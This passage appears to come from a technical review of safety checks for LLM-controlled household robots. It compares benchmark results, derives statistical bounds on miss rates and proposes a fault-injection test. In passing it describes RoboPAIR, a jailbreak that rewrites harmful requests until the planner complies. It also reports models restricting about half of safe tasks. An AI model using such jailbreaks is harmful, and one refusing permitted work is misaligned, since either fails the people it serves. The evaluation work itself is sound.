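1. **The rule.** The model receives the sentence about metal in the microwave and writes a formula. A program compares it with a reference formula by searching for a trace that satisfies one and violates the other.
2. **The plan.** The model writes a list of intermediate goals, and a program tests the list against the reference rules.
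3. **The movement.** The model turns the goals into actions, which a simulator carries out. A program tests what actually happened, including distances between objects.

The same model can produce different actions each time it attempts a task, so Zhan and colleagues run every task five times at the third level. They merge the runs into a tree that branches wherever the runs differ. Computation tree logic, a relative of linear temporal logic, can express rules about this tree, such as "on every branch, there is never metal in a running microwave". If a branch breaks the rule, the program returns that branch as a counterexample.

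Five runs can easily miss a rare failure. If the robot makes a dangerous mistake in 10% of runs, the chance that it appears in none of the five is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Zhan and colleagues therefore describe their method as detecting violations, not proving that there are none.

| Model | Rules translated correctly | Plans that are safe | Plans that are safe and reach the goal | Runs that are safe | Runs that are safe and reach the goal |
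|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 89.9% | 86.9% | 67.3% | 51.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.4% | 91.9% | 87.7% | 55.0% | 41.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.1% | 91.2% | 84.6% | 26.9% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.0% | 86.5% | 76.3% | 30.7% | 15.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 84.5% | 96.5% | 88.8% | 34.9% | 15.0% |

DeepSeek did best on rules and plans, but only about a third of its runs were safe. GPT-5.5 had the safest runs, although it translated fewer rules correctly than three of the other models. For these five models, a good score on rules and plans was a poor predictor of safe runs.

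SENTINEL ran its planning tests in VirtualHome and its movement tests on different tasks in AI2-THOR, so subtracting one column from the next doesn't give the share of safe plans that fail during execution. Some of the drop must come from the change of tasks and simulator. SENTINEL doesn't report how often the same task passes one level and fails the next.

In individual cases, a safe plan still failed. In one, the robot picked up a wine bottle and then opened an overhead cabinet, which hit the bottle. In 20 other tasks, the robot had to move a lit candle without bringing it within half a metre of anything flammable. None of GPT-5's 100 attempts was both safe and successful. In one attempt, the controller that chose the route carried the candle past a towel.

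Putting the formulas in the planner's prompt raised the share of safe runs for all four models that Zhan and colleagues compared. But for three of them, it lowered the share of runs that were both safe and reached the goal, from 19.6% to 11.1% in the case of Claude Sonnet 4. The safety rate alone can also be misleading. Gemma 3 27B, a small model, was safe in 87.6% of its long tasks but finished only 4.8% of them.

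The accuracy of formal scoring depends on the reference rules. One SENTINEL rule requires that whenever the stove is on, the saucepan must be on it at the next step, and another requires the same of the coffee pot. If both applied in the same kitchen, a robot that only made coffee would violate the saucepan rule.

### The same method in different papers

If a method has a fixed quality, different tests should give roughly similar results. They don't.

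| Method | Test | Dangerous cases that went ahead | Harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboGuard | Its own, against attacks | 2.3% | All allowed |
| RoboGuard | SafeGate's commands | 39% | 74.7% allowed |
| RoboGuard | SafeGate's simulated tasks | 28 of 30 | None in the test |
| SELP | SafeGate's commands | 26% | 85.5% allowed |
| AgentSpec | Its own | 0% | Success fell from 58.62% to 54.26% |
| AgentSpec | RoboSafe's | 66.22% | Success fell from 96.22% to 91.22% |
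| ThinkSafe | RoboSafe's | 7.56% | Success fell from 96.22% to 24.11% |

The exception is ThinkSafe, a model-based filter from SafeAgentBench that judges each step before the robot takes it. Yin and colleagues had already found that such a filter did not make agents much safer without making them worse at planning.

RoboGuard's rules are part of the explanation. Ravichandran and colleagues gave it three rules in their own tests: respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas. The seven harmful behaviours they tested included covert surveillance, running into a person and entering a forbidden zone, which closely match those rules. Obi and colleagues' commands came from household assistance, navigation and manipulation, and their paper doesn't list the rules they gave RoboGuard.

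The tests also cover different threats. Without RoboGuard, the planner refused almost all direct requests for the seven behaviours, and only 1.3% of attempts succeeded. The 92% rate came from RoboPAIR, a program that rewrites a request until the planner complies. The rewritten request never reaches RoboGuard's language model, so the rewording doesn't help the attacker. By contrast, a bottle with unknown contents is a less obvious danger, and nobody intends any harm.

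Obi and colleagues' 230 commands tested the decision made before a plan existed, which put RoboGuard at a disadvantage because it checks plans against a scene graph. The test suited SELP even less, because SELP is designed to make the robot follow the user's instruction correctly. An instruction like "bring the bottle to the person" contains no rule to break, and SELP authorized all ten of the simulated tasks that lacked important information.

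These differences don't fully explain the result. Of the 28 simulated tasks that RoboGuard authorized, 20 lacked important information or left a danger behind, and RoboGuard can't ask questions. The other 8 combined harmless elements in a dangerous way. RoboGuard's language model is meant to recognise such combinations from the scene, and Obi and colleagues don't explain why it failed.

The gap between AgentSpec's two results is even harder to explain, because both tests used SafeAgentBench. RoboSafe's stricter standard for refusals explains why AgentSpec's accurate refusal rate was only 25.33%, but not why two thirds of the hazardous instructions went ahead. AgentSpec's developers wrote their 12 rules after looking at a tenth of the dangerous cases. If RoboSafe's test used other rules, the gap mostly reflects that difference. Otherwise, something else must have gone wrong, such as predicates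 that didn't match the new agents' action names.

In both comparisons, the winning system belonged to the people who ran the test. They knew how to set up their own method and probably had less practice with the others. A simple safeguard would be to reproduce a rival system's published result before running that system on the new cases, and to publish the rule files for both systems.

### Small samples and rare hazards

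SafeGate authorized none of the 100 unsafe commands in its benchmark. To find out what this says about the true rate of missed hazards p, assume that the commands are independent and come from the same source as future ones. The chance of no miss in 100 cases is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. A one-sided 95% bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

```
(1 − p)^100  =  0.05
p            =  1 − 0.05^(1/100)  =  0.0295
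```

If a check misses none of n unsafe cases, the upper bound on its miss rate is roughly 3/n. The limit of about 3% given earlier for SafeGate is a bound of this kind. To show that a check misses fewer than one hazard in a thousand, testers would need about 3,000 unsafe cases without a miss.

The same calculation applies to one of the gaps above. RoboGuard blocked none of ten safe behaviours in its own tests, which puts the upper bound on its false block rate at 26%. In SafeGate's benchmark, RoboGuard blocked 21 of 83 safe commands, or 25%. The two results are consistent, because ten behaviours are too few to rule out a false block rate of one in four.

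Paraphrases add less information than new cases. In tests on a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard stopped all 35 harmful prompts, which gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 8% on the share of such prompts it would miss. But the prompts covered only seven behaviours, each worded five ways. If a check that recognises one wording nearly always recognises the other four, the sample is closer to seven independent cases, and the bound rises to about 35%.

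False blocks depend on how common danger is. SafeGate stopped 6 of 83 safe commands. Suppose a household gives its robot 10,000 commands and one in 1,000 is unsafe:

```
unsafe commands    10,000 / 1,000     =      10
safe commands      10,000 − 10        =   9,990
false blocks        9,990 × 6 / 83    =     722
```

Even if SafeGate catches all ten hazards, only 10 of its 732 blocks (1.4%) are justified. On the benchmark's clearly safe and unsafe commands, 94% of blocks were justified, because the benchmark had 100 unsafe commands and only 83 safe ones. At 50 commands a day, the family would get three or four false blocks a day and one real hazard every 20 days. About two thirds of the false blocks would be questions rather than refusals.

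The estimate of 722 false blocks is uncertain, because six out of 83 is compatible with a true rate of roughly 3% to 15%, which would mean between 300 and 1,500.

Base rates also help to compare methods. At one hazard per 1,000 commands, RoboSafe's figures imply the following cost in harmless tasks for each hazardous one prevented:

| Guardrail | Harmless tasks lost per hazard prevented |
|---|---|
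| RoboSafe | 91 |
| AgentSpec | 279 |
| ThinkSafe | 941 |

Whether preventing one accident is worth losing 91 errands depends on how serious the accident is. Most parents would accept that trade to keep a child from being scalded, but not to keep a mug from breaking.

### Newer models and real robots

SafeGate, RoboGuard and RoboSafe all used GPT-4o in their main tests, and RoboSafe used Gemini 2.5 Flash as its guard. No one appears to have published repeats of these tests with the leading models of autumn 2026. A newer model could list more hazards, but it could also find more ways to complete a dangerous task.

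Cui and colleagues tested newer models, but without a separate check. They used 1,632 decisions based on frames from generated videos. A decision counted as complete if the model chose the right kind of response, identified the hazard and proposed a workable next action.

| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Complete decisions, single image | 56.1% | 55.8% |
| Complete decisions, sequence of images | 61.5% | 57.2% |
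| Harmful request accepted, single image | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Necessary safeguard omitted, single image | 4.6% | 6.5% |
| Safe task restricted, single image | 49.2% | 41.7% |

Both models almost never accepted a harmful request, but they restricted close to half of the safe tasks. GPT-4o on its own had deferred on 48% of the safe commands in SafeGate's benchmark. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but newer models are clearly still unnecessarily cautious. The scoring is also lenient, since a response can pass by naming two safeguards when a task needs four.

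SENTINEL's feedback loop is the closest thing to a check on a 2026 planner. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a plan, received the counterexamples and revised it up to three times. The share of safe runs rose by 10.8 percentage points, compared with 5.2 when the feedback came from a model judge. In one task, which began with a spoon in the microwave, the planner removed the spoon before heating when it received the counterexample, but left it there in all three rounds of the judge's feedback.

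Zhan and colleagues then set up a similar task on a real robot arm, which had to heat corn in a microwave that contained an aluminium can. The arm carried out both a safe plan, which removed the can, and an unsafe one. This confirms that the condition describes something real, but one task is not enough to estimate an error rate.

*Inspect Robots* (2026) had six current models control a physical two-armed robot and gave them four unsafe instructions. In most trials, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash refused to mutilate a human-shaped object. In a separate test of skill, Astra scored 33 percentage points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol. The safety trials measured only the models' own refusals, with no independent check to stop a harmful action that a model accepted.

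Trials of complete checks on real robots remain small. The largest discussed here is RoboGuard's, which used 35 harmful prompts and ten safe behaviours. RoboSafe used two tasks, and SafeGate's real-robot results are only descriptive. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) finds that robot benchmarks are still concentrated in household simulators.

### A test that breaks things on purpose

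Most of these tests give the check a correct scene description and a fixed set of rules. Neither is available in a real kitchen, so a tester should deliberately introduce errors into both and measure how the check performs.

The procedure starts with pairs of cases, one dangerous and one safe, that differ in a single fact, such as whether the spoon in the microwave is metal or wooden. Other cases leave out a necessary fact, so the right response is to ask for it. People who didn't write the rules should write these cases and include hazards that the rule writers haven't seen.

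The tester then runs every case with the planner alone and again with the check, using the true world state and the complete rules. This gives a baseline. After that, the tester introduces one fault at a time:

| Fault | Example | Acceptable result | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | The fork's record has metal = false | Another sensor catches the error | The microwave starts |
| Missing object | The fork is absent from the world state | The robot looks inside first | The microwave starts |
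| Outdated value | A child adds the fork after the last look | The old value has expired, so the robot looks again | The microwave starts |
| Unknown value | Foam hides the inside of the cup | The robot looks again or asks | It starts, or it stops for good without asking |
| Missing rule | The tester deletes rule 1 | The system defers because nothing covers metal in a microwave | It authorizes the command |
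| Conflicting rules | See below | The system finds the conflict before it starts | The robot freezes with the microwave running |

To create the conflict, the tester can add the rule "The arm must not move while a child is within one metre." Rule 3 requires the robot to switch the microwave off within three steps, so if a child walks up while the microwave is running, the robot has to break one of the two rules. The designer should have decided beforehand which rule takes priority.

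The tester should inject some wrong values independently and repeat others across several images, because voting removes only independent errors. The tester should set the rates of both kinds of error from measurements with the robot's own camera.

Deleting the rules one by one also shows which hazards only one rule prevents. If the planner removes the fork anyway, the tester should record that separately, because the check did not prevent the hazard.

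A program with access to the true state should score the check, because the wrong value that causes a miss also appears in the check's own log. The tester should report the results for each fault separately, with the number of cases. If a check misses none of 60 dangerous cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is still about 5%.

Finally, a sample of the same cases should run on the real robot with harmless stand-ins: cold water for the coffee, a doll for the child, and a lamp wired to the microwave's switch instead of the heating element. If the robot fails to detect the fork more often in these runs than in the simulator, the injected faults were too mild.
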